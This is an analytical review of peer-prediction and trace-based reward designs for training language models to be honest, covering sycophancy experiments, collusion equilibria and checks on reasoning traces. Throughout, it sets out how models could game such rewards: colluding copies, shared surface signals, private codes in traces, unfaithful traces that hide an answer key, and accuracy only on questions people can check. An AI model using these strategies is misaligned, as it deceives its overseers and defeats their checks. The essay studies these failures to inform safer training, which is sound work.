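Robust BTS has a stronger guarantee than BTS for small groups, but it made the model more sycophantic. A version of Robust BTS that fixes the group's total reward, so that no equilibrium can give the group more than honesty does, had almost no effect. The Peer Truth Serum, which has the weakest guarantee, worked nearly as well as BTS. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the extra reward for rare answers reduces sycophancy, since BTS and the Peer Truth Serum have it and the two versions of Robust BTS don't. They also suggest that Robust BTS may have failed because its rewards depend on two other responses instead of all 64, which makes them noisier.

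Details of the experiment count against both explanations. The Peer Truth Serum also compares each response with a single peer, so noise of this kind doesn't always prevent learning. It also gave no extra reward for rare answers during the first pass through the data, because the program kept a separate record of past answers for each question and started every record at 50/50. All matches therefore earned the same reward, whichever answer they were on, but the model's sycophancy still fell at every check during that pass.

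This suggests that strengthening the majority answer may be enough. The untrained model answered about four fifths of the questions correctly even under pressure, so most groups probably had a correct majority. This explanation would also fit the success of the prediction score, but it doesn't explain why Robust BTS failed. That reward may give answers too little weight. For example, if the second respondent predicts 95%, the program can move the prediction by only 5 points. Training on plain majority agreement would be a useful comparison, which Mytsyk and colleagues leave to future work.

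### Other models and the cost

BTS had much less effect on some other models. With the prompt that asks only for the answer, changes under pressure rose by 1 percentage point for Llama-3.2-3B, 2 for Qwen3-4B and 3 for Gemma-3-4B, all of which could be due to chance. Qwen3-4B started at 10%, so it had little room to improve. For Phi-3-mini, the rate fell by 9 points, but the model later collapsed into answering identically with and without pressure, so Mytsyk and colleagues picked an earlier version by hand, using the correct answers.

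They also trained all five models on conversations in which a user pushes back over five turns. Every model held its position longer on average, and the improvement was clear for SmolLM3, Phi-3 and Gemma. However, the test counts an unreadable answer as giving in. For SmolLM3, the number of conversations with unreadable answers fell from 50 to 20 out of 200, so some of its improvement was in formatting.

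BTS training samples 64 responses per question and took roughly 80 times as much computation as fine-tuning on prepared examples with correct answers, yet that fine-tuning reduced changes under pressure to 1%. GRPO with a reward for correct answers took most of the computation that BTS did, so the difference comes mainly from the sampling. Mytsyk and colleagues' reconstruction of SMART used less computation, at least without counting its search, but reduced changes only to 17%. BTS makes the most sense where correct answers are hard to get, but tests on true/false questions with known answers can't show how well it works there.

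### What the score ignores in a trace

Every response in these experiments contains a trace, but only the answer and the percentage affect its BTS score, so a trace that contradicts the answer doesn't lower the score. In one printed training response, the whole trace is the sentence "I'll weigh the evidence". In another group, the question was whether Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, and the user claimed that the capital was Erdenet. Three responses in that group state that Ulaanbaatar is the capital and then answer "false".

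Contradictions also appeared after training. In a conversation about banning gutka, a chewing product made with areca nut, the trained model concluded in its trace that the health evidence justifies a ban, but rejected a ban in its answer.

Mytsyk and colleagues see such cases as sycophancy that arises when the model gives its answer. The printed traces from the true/false task suggest another cause. In the Mongolian example, the model judges the user's claim about Erdenet to be false and then answers the question with "false". It makes the same mistake in an example about prenatal vitamins. If this confusion is common, part of the improvement came from reading the question correctly rather than from resisting the user.

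As the prompt is worded, the model must predict what percentage of "people on Earth" will say "true", but the program scores the prediction against the 64 responses. If the model believes that a myth is widespread among people but rarely repeats it itself, its honest prediction gets a low score. Training then pushes it to give a percentage that it doesn't believe is accurate for people.

Even when BTS works as intended, it elicits only what the model believes. Mytsyk and colleagues point out that if this belief is wrong, the reward will preserve the error. A human crowd may include a few people who know better, but 64 samples from one network share the same training. Some samples may still reach a correct answer that the others miss, but this would help only if they also predicted the others' mistake.

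### What it would take to score free text

BTS needs a list of possible answers so that a program can count each answer and respondents can predict its share. Long traces are almost never identical, so in a group of 64 each would have a share of 1/64. To use BTS on traces, a program would have to group them, or the claims in them, by meaning. Goel's ratio avoids counting because a model can assign a probability to any text. But its baseline is the model's own starting probability, not other respondents' predictions, so Prelec's argument for honesty doesn't apply to it.

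Xu and colleagues' method of comparing texts statement by statement suggests a way to count how many traces share a claim. One model could extract claims such as "17 divides 391", another could judge which traces make each claim, and each respondent could predict what share of the others will make it. If 16 of the 64 traces make this claim and the average prediction was 10%, the claim scores log(0.25/0.10), or 0.916 nats, so the writer gets credit for a true step that few expected. But a false step can also score well. If 20 traces claim that the digits of 391 add up to 12, and the average prediction was 15%, that claim scores 0.734 nats. The judge's errors would also affect the scores, since vague claims could look common if it treated them all as equivalent.

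Prelec's theorem compares different answers to one fixed question, but the writer of a trace also chooses which claims to make. If the program added up the claims' scores, the writer could gain by listing every claim it expected to be surprisingly common. If the program averaged them, the writer could gain by leaving out ordinary steps that the argument needs.

A designer could avoid this by asking fixed questions about the reasoning. After each answer, the model could state whether the user's opinion had influenced that answer and predict how many of the other responses would report the same influence. The psychologists answered similar questions about their own research, but they could remember what they had done. A model may not be able to identify what led to its answer. If it denies the influence in all 64 responses and confidently predicts that the others will contain the same denial,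 every response scores zero, whether or not the denials are true.

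## Manipulation and collusion in peer-based rewards

Prelec and Miller et al. each proved that honesty is an equilibrium under their payments, so a participant who expects the others to be honest does best to be honest too. Honesty isn't guaranteed, because the same payments also support equilibria in which the reports contain no information about the answer, and participants may earn more in those.

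### When everyone says "yes"

In the earlier example, two observers each have evidence that is right 80% of the time, and their honest reports match 68% of the time. Under Miller and colleagues' payment, the first observer's report raises the reader's probability that the second will report the same thing from 50% to 68%, and an honest report earns 0.066 nats on average.

If both observers always say "yes", the reader moves in the right direction every time. Each observer earns log(0.68/0.5), or 0.307 nats, more than four times the reward for honesty. Always saying "yes" is also an equilibrium, because an observer who switched to "no" would earn −0.446 nats.

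Participants can drift into this equilibrium without planning to. Suppose a share *h* of the possible peers always say "yes" and the rest are honest. An observer whose evidence points to "no" then expects its peer to say "yes" with probability *h* + 0.32(1 − *h*), which exceeds 50% once *h* is above about 26%. Beyond that point, "yes" is the better report whatever the evidence, and each observer who switches to always saying "yes" raises *h*, which gives the others more reason to switch.

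The problem also arises with other numbers. In *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, Jurca and Faltings (2009) cite their earlier result that every payment of this kind, with two possible reports and one peer for comparison, has at least one lying equilibrium that pays more than honesty.

If the reader recomputes its forecasts from the actual reports, which are all "yes", it will give "yes" a probability of 100% both before and after it sees the first report, so the payment becomes log(1/1), or zero. If it recomputed only the baseline and still moved to 68% after the report, the payment would be −0.386 nats. Always saying "yes" is still an equilibrium, since no report can improve a perfect forecast, but it now pays less than honesty.

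A reader with fixed weights, such as Qiu and colleagues' experts, is closer to the first case. The few earlier answers in its prompt may suggest that Bob always says "yes", but Alice can still earn a reward if the reader has any doubt left. Training the reader along with the writers would bring that reward closer to zero. Mytsyk and colleagues' model collapsed into a single answer when nothing kept the predicted shares accurate.

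Even a reward of zero doesn't move a model back towards honesty. GRPO learns from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so a model whose dishonest responses all get zero may keep giving them.

### Inverted answers

Now suppose both observers report the opposite of what their evidence indicates. Their reports still match 68% of the time, so each still earns 0.066 nats, even from a reader that takes the reports at face value. If only one observer went back to reporting honestly, that observer would expect −0.205 nats. Recomputing the baseline doesn't help, because inverting both reports leaves the mutual information unchanged.

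Kong and Schoenebeck proved that a designer can break this tie only with outside knowledge. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes a modified version of Miller and colleagues' method in which honesty earns a strictly higher reward than any other equilibrium, but the designer has to know the participants' full prior. Ruling out a complete inversion requires less knowledge. If the designer knows that "yes" is the right answer to most of the questions, mostly "no" reports reveal the inversion.

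Language models start this kind of training using "yes" and "no" in their ordinary senses, so a complete swap of the two meanings seems unlikely, and a few questions with known answers would expose it. Words for degrees of confidence could shift with less chance of being noticed. If every copy of a model came to write "certainly" where it used to write "probably", and "beyond doubt" where it used to write "certainly", a reader that adapted to the change would give the same rewards as before.

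### Cheap shared signals

Recomputing the baseline removes the reward for constant answers because they never vary. Participants can still earn a reward by reporting something that varies from question to question but has nothing to do with the answer. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives the example of students who grade each other's essays. They could base their grades on length or the number of grammatical mistakes, which they can all see at a glance.

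Suppose each question has a surface feature that is present half the time and is unrelated to the answer. Each observer reads it correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, so they read it alike in 90.5% of cases. If both say "yes" when they see the feature and "no" when they don't, the mutual information between their reports is

0.905 × log(0.905/0.5) + 0.095 × log(0.095/0.5) = 0.379 nats

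That is almost six times the reward for honest evidence, although the reports carry no information about the answer. (If the observers read the feature the same way 95% of the time, the reward would be 0.495 nats.) The data processing inequality doesn't rule out this gain, because it limits what an observer can gain by distorting one signal, and these observers have switched to another.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that this problem affects every payment that compares only the participants' reports and requires no knowledge of how their signals are distributed. Such a payment can't distinguish the signal the designer wants from an irrelevant one. If one signal pays better than another, there is a possible world in which the better-paid signal is the irrelevant one. If the wanted signal takes effort to obtain, there is always a world in which everyone is better off reporting the irrelevant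 one, because two signals with the same statistics earn the same payment and the irrelevant one takes no effort.

Reasoning traces complicate the argument in two ways. First, the reader used to measure information gain is usually given the question. If the question contains the feature and the reader has learned the convention, it can predict the peer's report without the trace, so the trace earns nothing. The trace still earns a reward when the reader hasn't learned the convention, or when the shared signal is a habit of the writers that a smaller reader lacks. Second, a single yes/no report can convey either the evidence or the feature, but a trace can include both. Including both would earn about 0.445 nats, so the feature need not displace the evidence unless space is short.

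### Models that share mistakes

Copies of one model already have the same habits, so they hardly need a separate shared signal. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) examined whether agreement among models can replace checking an answer. They gave five open models, with 4 to 235 billion parameters, yes/no questions from three existing benchmarks and 100 forecasting questions about events after the models' training data ended. They collected 25 answers per question from each model and combined them using five rules, including a majority vote and the "surprisingly popular" rule. No rule consistently did better than a single answer, and on the forecasting questions all five performed at chance level.

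On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. The exam's makers had kept questions that leading models got wrong, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary questions, but it shows that the surprisingly popular rule can be wrong much more often than right. An appendix reports large gains from the rule on this exam, but the paper's tables show none.

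Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the failure to correlated errors. On MATH problems where a model's most frequent answer was wrong, that answer made up 65% to 87% of its wrong responses. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, changed the most frequent answer in only 2.9% of cases. They also showed models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. The strings gave no basis for choosing, yet agreement between some pairs of models reached 0.35 on a scale where 0 is the agreement their overall preferences would produce by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes/no question with evenly split answers, 0.35 would mean matching 67.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the two honest observers. A payment based on matching would therefore reward these uninformed choices about as well as honest evidence.

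*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a benchmark from October 2026, reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The 87% agreement is better evidence of shared mistakes than the vote's lower score, which can result simply from including weaker models.

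*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) predicts that crowds of models will help where their errors are only weakly correlated. It cites an earlier study in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. That study had only 31 questions, so it could have missed a fairly large difference.

In Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' experiments, models predicted how other models would vote much better than they judged whether an answer was correct. This is the most troubling result for peer prediction, which rewards predicting votes directly but rewards judging correctness only to the extent that the peers are right.

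### What people did

People paid this way do find the uninformative equilibria. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues ran the first controlled experiment on whether participants in peer prediction settle on honesty. They recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and told them a Halloween story in which a group of children visit a house that is equally likely to be one of two types. One type gives out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both give out gummy bears the rest of the time. Each child privately receives one candy, and a clown pays each child according to what that child and the others claim to have received. The researchers told the workers that any claim was allowed.

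Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds. Players could see a summary of the others' earlier claims but couldn't talk to each other. The researchers tested four payment rules and used a statistical model to infer each player's strategy. The table shows how the games ended.

| Payment rule | Pay per round if all claims are the same | Expected pay for honesty | Games that ended with fixed, uninformative claims | Games that ended honest |
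|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on M&M's pays most | $1.50 or $1.20 | $0.91 | 46% with everyone claiming M&M's | 5% |
| Both matches pay the same | $1.50 | $0.98 | 36% with everyone claiming gummy bears | under 4% |
| Identical claims are not an equilibrium | $0.80 | $0.90 | under 5%, split three to one | none |
| Identical claims pay very little | $0.15 | $0.50 | under 2% | none |

Under the first rule, only 8% of games began with everyone claiming M&M's. Under the second, the payments did not favor gummy bears, but gummy bears were slightly more common (55% of candies), and players said afterwards that they had noticed this and coordinated on it. So a small imbalance in honest reports can start the drift.

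The last two rules removed the temptation, but players didn't settle on honest reporting in any game. Under the third rule, more than half of the players used a strategy close to reporting either candy at random, possibly because they didn't understand the payments. Deterring one bad equilibrium evidently isn't enough to lead people to the truthful one.

In a fifth version, players received a flat $0.90 per round whatever they claimed, and two thirds of them were honest throughout. They also played alone and saw nobody else's claims, so pay was not the only difference from the other versions. Being honest took no extra effort, so Gao, Mao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may do harm where honesty is as easy as acting strategically, and may be better suited to tasks where honesty takes much more effort.

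### Payments that punish unanimity

One remedy is to compare each report with several others and pay nothing when they all agree. Jurca and Faltings, in *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*, use the example of customers who rate a plumber. Most plumbers are good, but even good ones sometimes do bad work. A simple rule pays $1.54 for matching another customer's positive rating and $2.62 for matching a negative one. Honest customers average about $1.40, so they would all earn more if everyone always gave the same rating.

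With four customers, the new rule pays $6.29 for a positive rating if exactly two of the other three are positive, and $12.37 for a negative rating if exactly one of the other three is positive. It also makes two tiny payments for disagreeing with all three of the others, and pays nothing in every other case. Customers who rate honestly now earn about $1.82 on average, while customers who all give the same rating earn nothing.

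This works if all the colluders have to follow the same strategy. If they can take different roles, three of them can always give a negative rating while the fourth always gives a positive one. The three earn $12.37 each and the fourth earns almost nothing, so the average is $9.28, and none of them gains by changing its own rating. Jurca and Faltings prove that such an equilibrium always exists when the group can coordinate fully in advance. A designer can choose payments that make at least one member worse off than if everyone were honest, which may stop the group from forming. But if members can share their earnings, or one person controls them all, nothing prevents collusion.

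Collusion is easier to prevent if some participants always stay honest. Payments can then sometimes make honesty each colluder's best choice, whatever the others do, provided that colluders make up less than half of the participants. In numerical tests, the required payments rose steeply once colluders exceeded a third. Numbers also mattered in Qiu and colleagues' tests with groups in which half the members were deceptive.

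When one training process updates every participant, there is no independent honest majority, because a change in the shared weights affects every copy. A trainer could create one by using frozen older versions of the model as peers. The frozen versions can't learn to collude, but they can't improve either, so the writer would get the most reward by learning to predict the old model, including its mistakes.

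### Scoring across many questions

A second remedy uses other questions to measure how much agreement is unremarkable. Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced it for crowdsourced judgments in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013), which also treats the effort behind a judgment as something the participant chooses. In its simplest form, two participants answer two questions, and each receives

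1 if their reports on the second question match − 1 if its report on the second question matches the peer's report on the first

The two honest observers match 68% of the time on the same question and 50% of the time across questions, so each earns 0.18 on average. Two observers who always say "yes" match every time, both on the same question and across questions, so they earn zero. The table shows the results of three payments for the strategies described so far, assuming both observers follow the same strategy.

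| What both observers report | Reader that assumes honesty (nats) | Mutual information (nats) | Matches, minus matches across questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their evidence | 0.066 | 0.066 | 0.18 |
| Always "yes" | 0.307 | 0 | 0 |
| The opposite of their evidence | 0.066 | 0.066 | 0.18 |
| A surface feature, each reading 95% reliable | 0.236 | 0.379 | 0.405 |

So the second remedy deals with constant answers, but not with inversion or cheap shared signals.

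When a question has more than two possible answers, rewarding only exact matches is too crude, because related answers are also evidence for each other. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Parkes and colleagues, 2016) therefore gives credit for every pair of answers that occur together more often than chance. Under this correlated agreement mechanism, no strategy earns a higher reward than honesty, and strategies that ignore the evidence earn strictly less. The designer has to know which pairs of answers are correlated or estimate this from many questions.

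Some dishonest strategies can still tie with honesty. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) gives a condition for honesty to score strictly higher, which is that no two answers have the same pattern of positive and negative correlations. Suppose "probably yes" and "certainly yes" are each positively correlated with themselves and with each other, and negatively correlated with "no". The payment then treats them as the same answer, so a participant loses nothing by saying "certainly yes" when they mean "probably yes", which is a serious gap in a reward meant to elicit honest confidence.

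*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) notes that mechanisms of this type assume the questions are independent and statistically alike. The proofs usually also assume that each participant uses one strategy for all questions. Training questions for language models are rarely alike. If half the questions are medical and half are legal, two copies that always say "yes" to medical questions and "no" to legal ones will match every time on the same question and half the time across questions, so they earn 0.5, compared with 0.18 for honesty. Drawing both questions from the same subject would remove this reward, but a designer would also have to match the questions on every other feature that the copies could use.

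### Correcting for a peer's errors

*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) aims to reward accuracy rather than just correlation with a peer's report. It uses the peer's report as a noisy substitute for the correct answer and adjusts the score so that the noise cancels on average.

Suppose the peer is wrong 20% of the time, whichever answer is correct. Let *S* be the forecaster's ordinary score if the peer's report is the correct answer, and *S*′ its score if the other answer is correct. The surrogate score is

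(0.8 *S* − 0.2 *S*′) / 0.6

Under the Brier rule, a forecast of 80% for "yes" scores −0.04 if the correct answer is "yes" and −0.64 if it is "no". The surrogate score is 0.16 when the peer answers "yes" and −0.84 when the peer answers "no". If the correct answer is "yes", the peer answers "yes" 80% of the time, so the surrogate score averages 0.8 × 0.16 − 0.2 × 0.84 = −0.04, the same as the ordinary score. The forecaster should therefore state its real belief, as it should when scored against the correct answer.

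In practice nobody knows the peer's error rates, so the program estimates them from the reports on many questions. Liu and colleagues prove that, with enough questions and participants, honest forecasting is then the best strategy whatever the others do. On 14 datasets of human forecasts, their method's scores also tracked true accuracy better than those of earlier peer prediction methods.

The guarantee requires similar questions, consistent strategies, and evidence that is independent across participants given the correct answer. It also requires knowing whether "yes" or "no" is more often correct, which rules out inversion. Liu and colleagues state that no method without access to the truth can work if participants have side information they can coordinate on.

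Copies of one model break the independence assumption even if they never coordinate. Suppose they are right 80% of the time but always make the same mistakes. They never disagree, so the program estimates an error rate of zero. Each copy then scores best by claiming 100% confidence in answers that are right 80% of the time. The reward would make the model overconfident even though its scores would look perfect.

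### Participants that learn

All these results concern participants who work out their best strategy rather than learn from their rewards. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, ask whether learners come to report honestly when they answer yes/no questions repeatedly. A common minimum standard for learners is "no regret", which means that in the long run they earn about as much per round as the best single strategy would have earned. They prove that this standard doesn't guarantee honesty, because under any payment that depends on a limited number of recent rounds, two no-regret learners can follow a fixed sequence of reports that ignores their evidence.

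They show that if two learners choose among strategies according to the reward each strategy would have received so far, then under Dasgupta and Ghosh's reward rule they are certain to end up either both reporting honestly or both inverting their evidence. Honest reports are rewarded only when the peer is informative too, so early successes reinforce each other, while constant answers receive zero reward on average.

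This is the most encouraging theorem for model training, but it allows each learner only four strategies: honesty, inversion, always "yes" and always "no". A fifth strategy would be to report the surface feature from the table. If a share *x* of participants do this and the rest are honest, reporting the feature earns 0.405*x* and honesty earns 0.18(1 − *x*), so honesty does better as long as *x* is below about 31%. A model that starts out answering sincerely would therefore tend to stay honest, but one that starts out with a strong shared habit, such as reporting this feature, might not.

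The risk of collusion also depends on how the trainer compares rewards. Under GRPO, if all the responses in a group switched to the surface feature together, their advantages would not change. The higher reward that attracts people to collusion therefore does not directly reinforce it in the model, and where training starts matters more than the size of the reward. This protection disappears if the trainer gives cooperating copies their total reward and compares teams. Sharing the total removed the reason to withhold evidence in a prediction market, but here it would reinforce any joint strategy that raised everyone's reward.

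### Occasional checks against known answers

The limits described so far come from comparing reports only with each other. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore consider a designer who can check some reports against a trusted evaluation, as when a teaching assistant grades a few of the essays. The designer could add these checks to peer prediction, or use the checks alone and pay a flat amount for every unchecked report.

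With flat pay, each participant faces a decision that doesn't depend on the others. If the designer checks a share *p* of reports, honesty is the best strategy when

*p* × (expected payment for honesty when checked − expected payment for the cheap signal when checked) ≥ cost of the effort

Suppose the designer gives a checked report one point if it matches the correct answer and subtracts one point if it matches the answer to another question. Honest observers average 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 points, and observers who report the surface feature average zero. If looking at the evidence takes effort equivalent to 0.03 points, checking 10% of reports is enough. If it takes no effort, checking any positive share is enough.

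Suppose instead that unchecked reports earn Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, and that the evidence takes no effort to examine. When everyone reports the surface feature, a lone observer who turns honest gains 0.3*p* from the checks but loses 0.405(1 − *p*) in peer payments, so turning honest pays only if the designer checks more than 57% of reports. A weaker standard requires only that the group as a whole earn more from honesty than from reporting the surface feature, but meeting it still requires checking about 43%. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that adding peer prediction never reduces the number of checks this weaker standard requires, for all the methods they knew of that work without knowledge of the signals' distribution.

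The standard is demanding because honesty must be at least as attractive to everyone as any other equilibrium, including equilibria the participants would never have found. The theorem also concerns incentives, not how much a model can learn from its rewards. Under GRPO, a flat reward for unchecked questions provides no training signal, so the flat-reward method amounts to ordinary training on the checked questions alone. Peer scores provide a signal on the unchecked questions, and in Qiu and colleagues' experiment that signal was good enough to repair a deceptive model.

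Spot checks are the only one of these remedies that doesn't depend on independence between the participants, so they still work when one training process shapes them all. But they do require that participants not know which reports the designer will check. A student can't tell which essays the teaching assistant will grade, but a model might be able to tell which questions people can check, because those are likely to be shorter, easier or from different subjects than the others. Training could then make the model accurate on the questions people can check and leave it free to follow its peers on the rest.

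A designer who can check only a few items could also choose which ones to check. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest letting the reports influence that choice, to catch uninformative equilibria sooner. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, a summary of research on polling several models, likewise recommends treating agreement as a possible warning sign that a question needs evidence, tools or a person.

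## Reward designs that add a check on the trace

A trace can lead to a correct answer on a spot check even if it is false or omits the real reason. Researchers have therefore tried rewards that depend on more than the answer and a fully informed reader's forecast. Some involve hiding the question from the reader or adding a second score for the trace, while others apply to a separate report. A writer can still earn all of them without telling the truth, in one case by announcing the answer.

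### Hiding the question from the reader

A reader that sees both the question and the trace can ignore the trace and work from the question. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, take the question away, so the reader has to predict the answer from the trace alone. (A process is Markovian if its next step depends only on its present state, which here is the text of the trace.) Write *c*₀ for a trace that the original model writes for the same question, and *q*₀ for the original model's probabilities. The reward is

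*r*(*c*) = log *q*(*y* | *c*) − log *q*₀(*y* | *c*₀)

The second term cancels when the program compares traces within a group, as RLP's baseline does. Like JEPO, the method also trains the reader directly to produce the answer after each trace.

When the question is hidden from the reader, the writer has evidence that the reader lacks, so theories about paying for information fit better. But the writer also earns some of the reward by restating the question. In one experiment, the writer read part of a Wikipedia article and had 50 tokens to help the reader predict the next 100. The printed trace for a passage on cell death is mostly a summary of the passage.

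Viteri and colleagues also penalize traces for drifting from ordinary text. The penalty is 0.1 times the KL divergence from the trained writer's distribution over traces to the original model's. It would be large for a private code made of strange text but can be small for one made of ordinary text. If the writer signals "yes" or "no" by choosing between two equally common opening words, the divergence is 0.693 nats and the penalty only 0.069. The program rescales the rewards within each group, so it is hard to say how large a gain would outweigh this penalty. The penalty also does little to discourage announcing the answer in plain words, since that is ordinary text too.

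The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B before training, after training with the question visible, and after training with it hidden.

| Test | Before | Question visible | Question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school word problems | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| SVAMP, simpler word problems | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |
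| Sums of fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |

Hiding the question lowered scores by 13 points on MMLU and 6 on GSM8K, but barely changed them elsewhere. The low scores before training are a little misleading, because traces on GSM8K were limited to 100 tokens. In a printed example, the original model uses all 100 setting up an equation it never solves. Part of the improvement probably came from learning to reach the answer within the limit.

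To check that the answers depended on the traces, the researchers deleted or replaced parts of the traces and compared the drop in performance with that of the model trained with the question visible. On Wikipedia, the model without the question lost 0.24 nats more when they damaged 20% of the trace, and 0.98 nats more when they damaged all of it. On the question sets, its accuracy fell by 8.9 percentage points more on average, ranging from 25.0 points more on ARC to 1.5 points less on the sums. Much of this difference follows from the design, since a reader without the question has little besides the trace to use. The tests show that the reader uses the trace, but not that the writer found the answer by writing the trace.

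### Does transfer to other models show ordinary language?

The main evidence against private codes is that other models could use the traces. As Llama's reward rose during training on GSM8K, Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2 also assigned higher probabilities to the correct answers when given Llama's traces. GPT-2 is much smaller and shouldn't be able to decode a sophisticated hidden message. Viteri and colleagues conclude that the traces express their reasoning in natural language.

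This doesn't follow, because the traces also contain the answer. A printed trace for one of the sums includes the sentence "The answer is 761", and a trace about the weights of two frogs ends with the larger one weighing 108 pounds more. GPT-2 can copy 761 or 108 without following the steps. The steps in both traces are readable and correct, but GPT-2 might have predicted the answers just as well if the steps had been nonsense.

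Transfer to GPT-2 rules out the possibility that the traces convey the answer only in a code private to Llama. To test whether the steps contribute, researchers could delete the final answer before showing the trace to GPT-2, or keep the answer and scramble everything before it. In the corruption tests on GSM8K, cutting text from the end of the trace hurt the model that didn't see the question by 10.5 points more than the model that did, compared with 4.4 points more for cutting from the start. This is consistent with the model copying the conclusion, although the last steps of the calculation are also near the end.

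A writer that already knows the answer can earn the full reward by stating it in the trace. Viteri and colleagues consider this unlikely because a model usually needs the trace to solve a hard problem. That is plausible for an 8-billion-parameter model adding fifteen numbers, but it is a weak safeguard for a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which can solve some competition problems without writing out any reasoning. Viteri and colleagues claim only that the trace is sufficient for the answer, not that it mirrors the model's internal computation.

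The design also doesn't require the trace to be true. In an appendix, Viteri and colleagues discuss a model that guards a diamond and can predict what a security camera will show. They would train it to write messages that help a person predict the footage too. If someone tampers with the camera, the most helpful message describes the false picture. They acknowledge that their approach favors a model that reports what the person would believe about the diamond over one that reports its own beliefs.

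### Rewarding dependence and sufficiency

In Yu and colleagues' puzzle experiments, training on correct answers alone often made answers depend less on the trace and made traces less sufficient. Some traces ended up containing no reasoning. After training on futoshiki, a number puzzle, Llama-3.2-3B's trace was just the prompt's placeholder text, "reasoning process here".

They then added their measures of dependence and sufficiency, one at a time, to the reward for a correct answer. Dependence, which they call causal importance, is

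average over *k* of JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T)

*p*ₖ is the probability of the model's final answer when the program cuts the trace after *k* tokens, and *p*_T is its probability after the whole trace. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences from two distributions to their midpoint. If the final answer's probability stays at 10% until the last line and then rises to 95%, the score is about 0.43 nats. If it stays at 90% before that rise, the score is below 0.005 nats. To save computation during training, the program cut the trace at only ten places.

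The sufficiency reward is 1 if a verifier model, GPT-4o-mini, gets the same answer from the trace with and without the question. The idea comes from prover-verifier games, which Kirchner and colleagues used in 2024 to make solutions easier to check. They trained a prover model to write solutions that a weaker verifier would recognize as correct. They also trained a "sneaky" prover to write wrong solutions that would fool the verifier, which made it harder to fool. The sufficiency reward doesn't use a sneaky prover, and its verifier isn't trained.

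Adding either reward generally raised both measures and left final accuracy about the same. The model might have raised sufficiency just by repeating the question in its trace, so Yu and colleagues measured sufficiency again after removing paraphrases of the question, and still found an improvement. The traces also contained more concrete steps and explicit calculations. The verifier was too resource-intensive for more than one run with the sufficiency reward, so the size of that reward's effect is uncertain.

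On eight tasks with especially poor traces, training the model to imitate 64 worked solutions from a stronger model before starting reinforcement learning raised final dependence from about 0.05 to 0.4 and sufficiency from below 0.1 to about 0.65. On the hardest problems in MATH, the reward for correct answers was enough by itself to raise dependence from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. The added rewards therefore seem most useful where a model can do the task without writing its reasoning, as one would expect from the argument from necessity.

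The dependence score is an average over the whole trace, so it is higher the later the answer becomes predictable. If the jump from 10% to 95% comes halfway through, the score falls from 0.43 to about 0.22. A writer that knows the answer can therefore raise its score by withholding it and filling the space with other text. Discounted step rewards instead encourage the writer to announce the answer early.

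Dependence also doesn't guarantee an honest account of the cause. The model that copied "not prime" from an answer key could learn to give this answer only after writing out 17 × 23. Its answer would then depend on the trace, but the trace would still omit the key.

A model can game the sufficiency reward in simpler ways. The program deletes only exact copies of the answer, so "one less than 762" would still lead the verifier to 761 both times. The measures of answer leakage from around 2020 had the same problem. The formula as printed would even give full credit if the verifier found no answer either time, although vague traces scored near zero in practice, so the code may handle this case differently. More importantly, the verifier is instructed to follow the trace exactly and not to use outside knowledge, so a false step doesn't lower the reward as long as the verifier can follow it.

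### Checking each step against a source

A reward for true steps needs something to check them against. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) use questions that a model has to answer from a given passage, and they call a sentence faithful if the passage supports it. "Supported" is a clearer word, because such a sentence might not report what led the model to its answer.

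They first measured the problem in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. On questions about news articles, 67.4% of its answers were supported, but only 6.0% of its traces were supported in every sentence. Many of the unsupported sentences were irrelevant to the answer. Counting only the sentences that mattered most raised the share of fully supported traces to 39.1%.

Some of these errors clearly came from misreading the articles, even though the final answers were right. The researchers took traces with correct answers and unsupported steps, and had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on those steps. The small model gave unsupported answers to 59.5% of the new questions. This rate is higher than it would be for typical questions, because the researchers kept the question with the most errors out of every five.

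FaithRL checks every sentence of a trace with a small model built to detect unsupported statements. If the final answer is wrong, the whole trace gets −1. If it is right, each supported sentence gets 1 and each unsupported one −1. When the checker finds an unsupported sentence, FaithRL also cuts the trace just before it and has the model continue again from the supported part. The original and new traces share an opening, so any difference in their rewards comes from what follows it.

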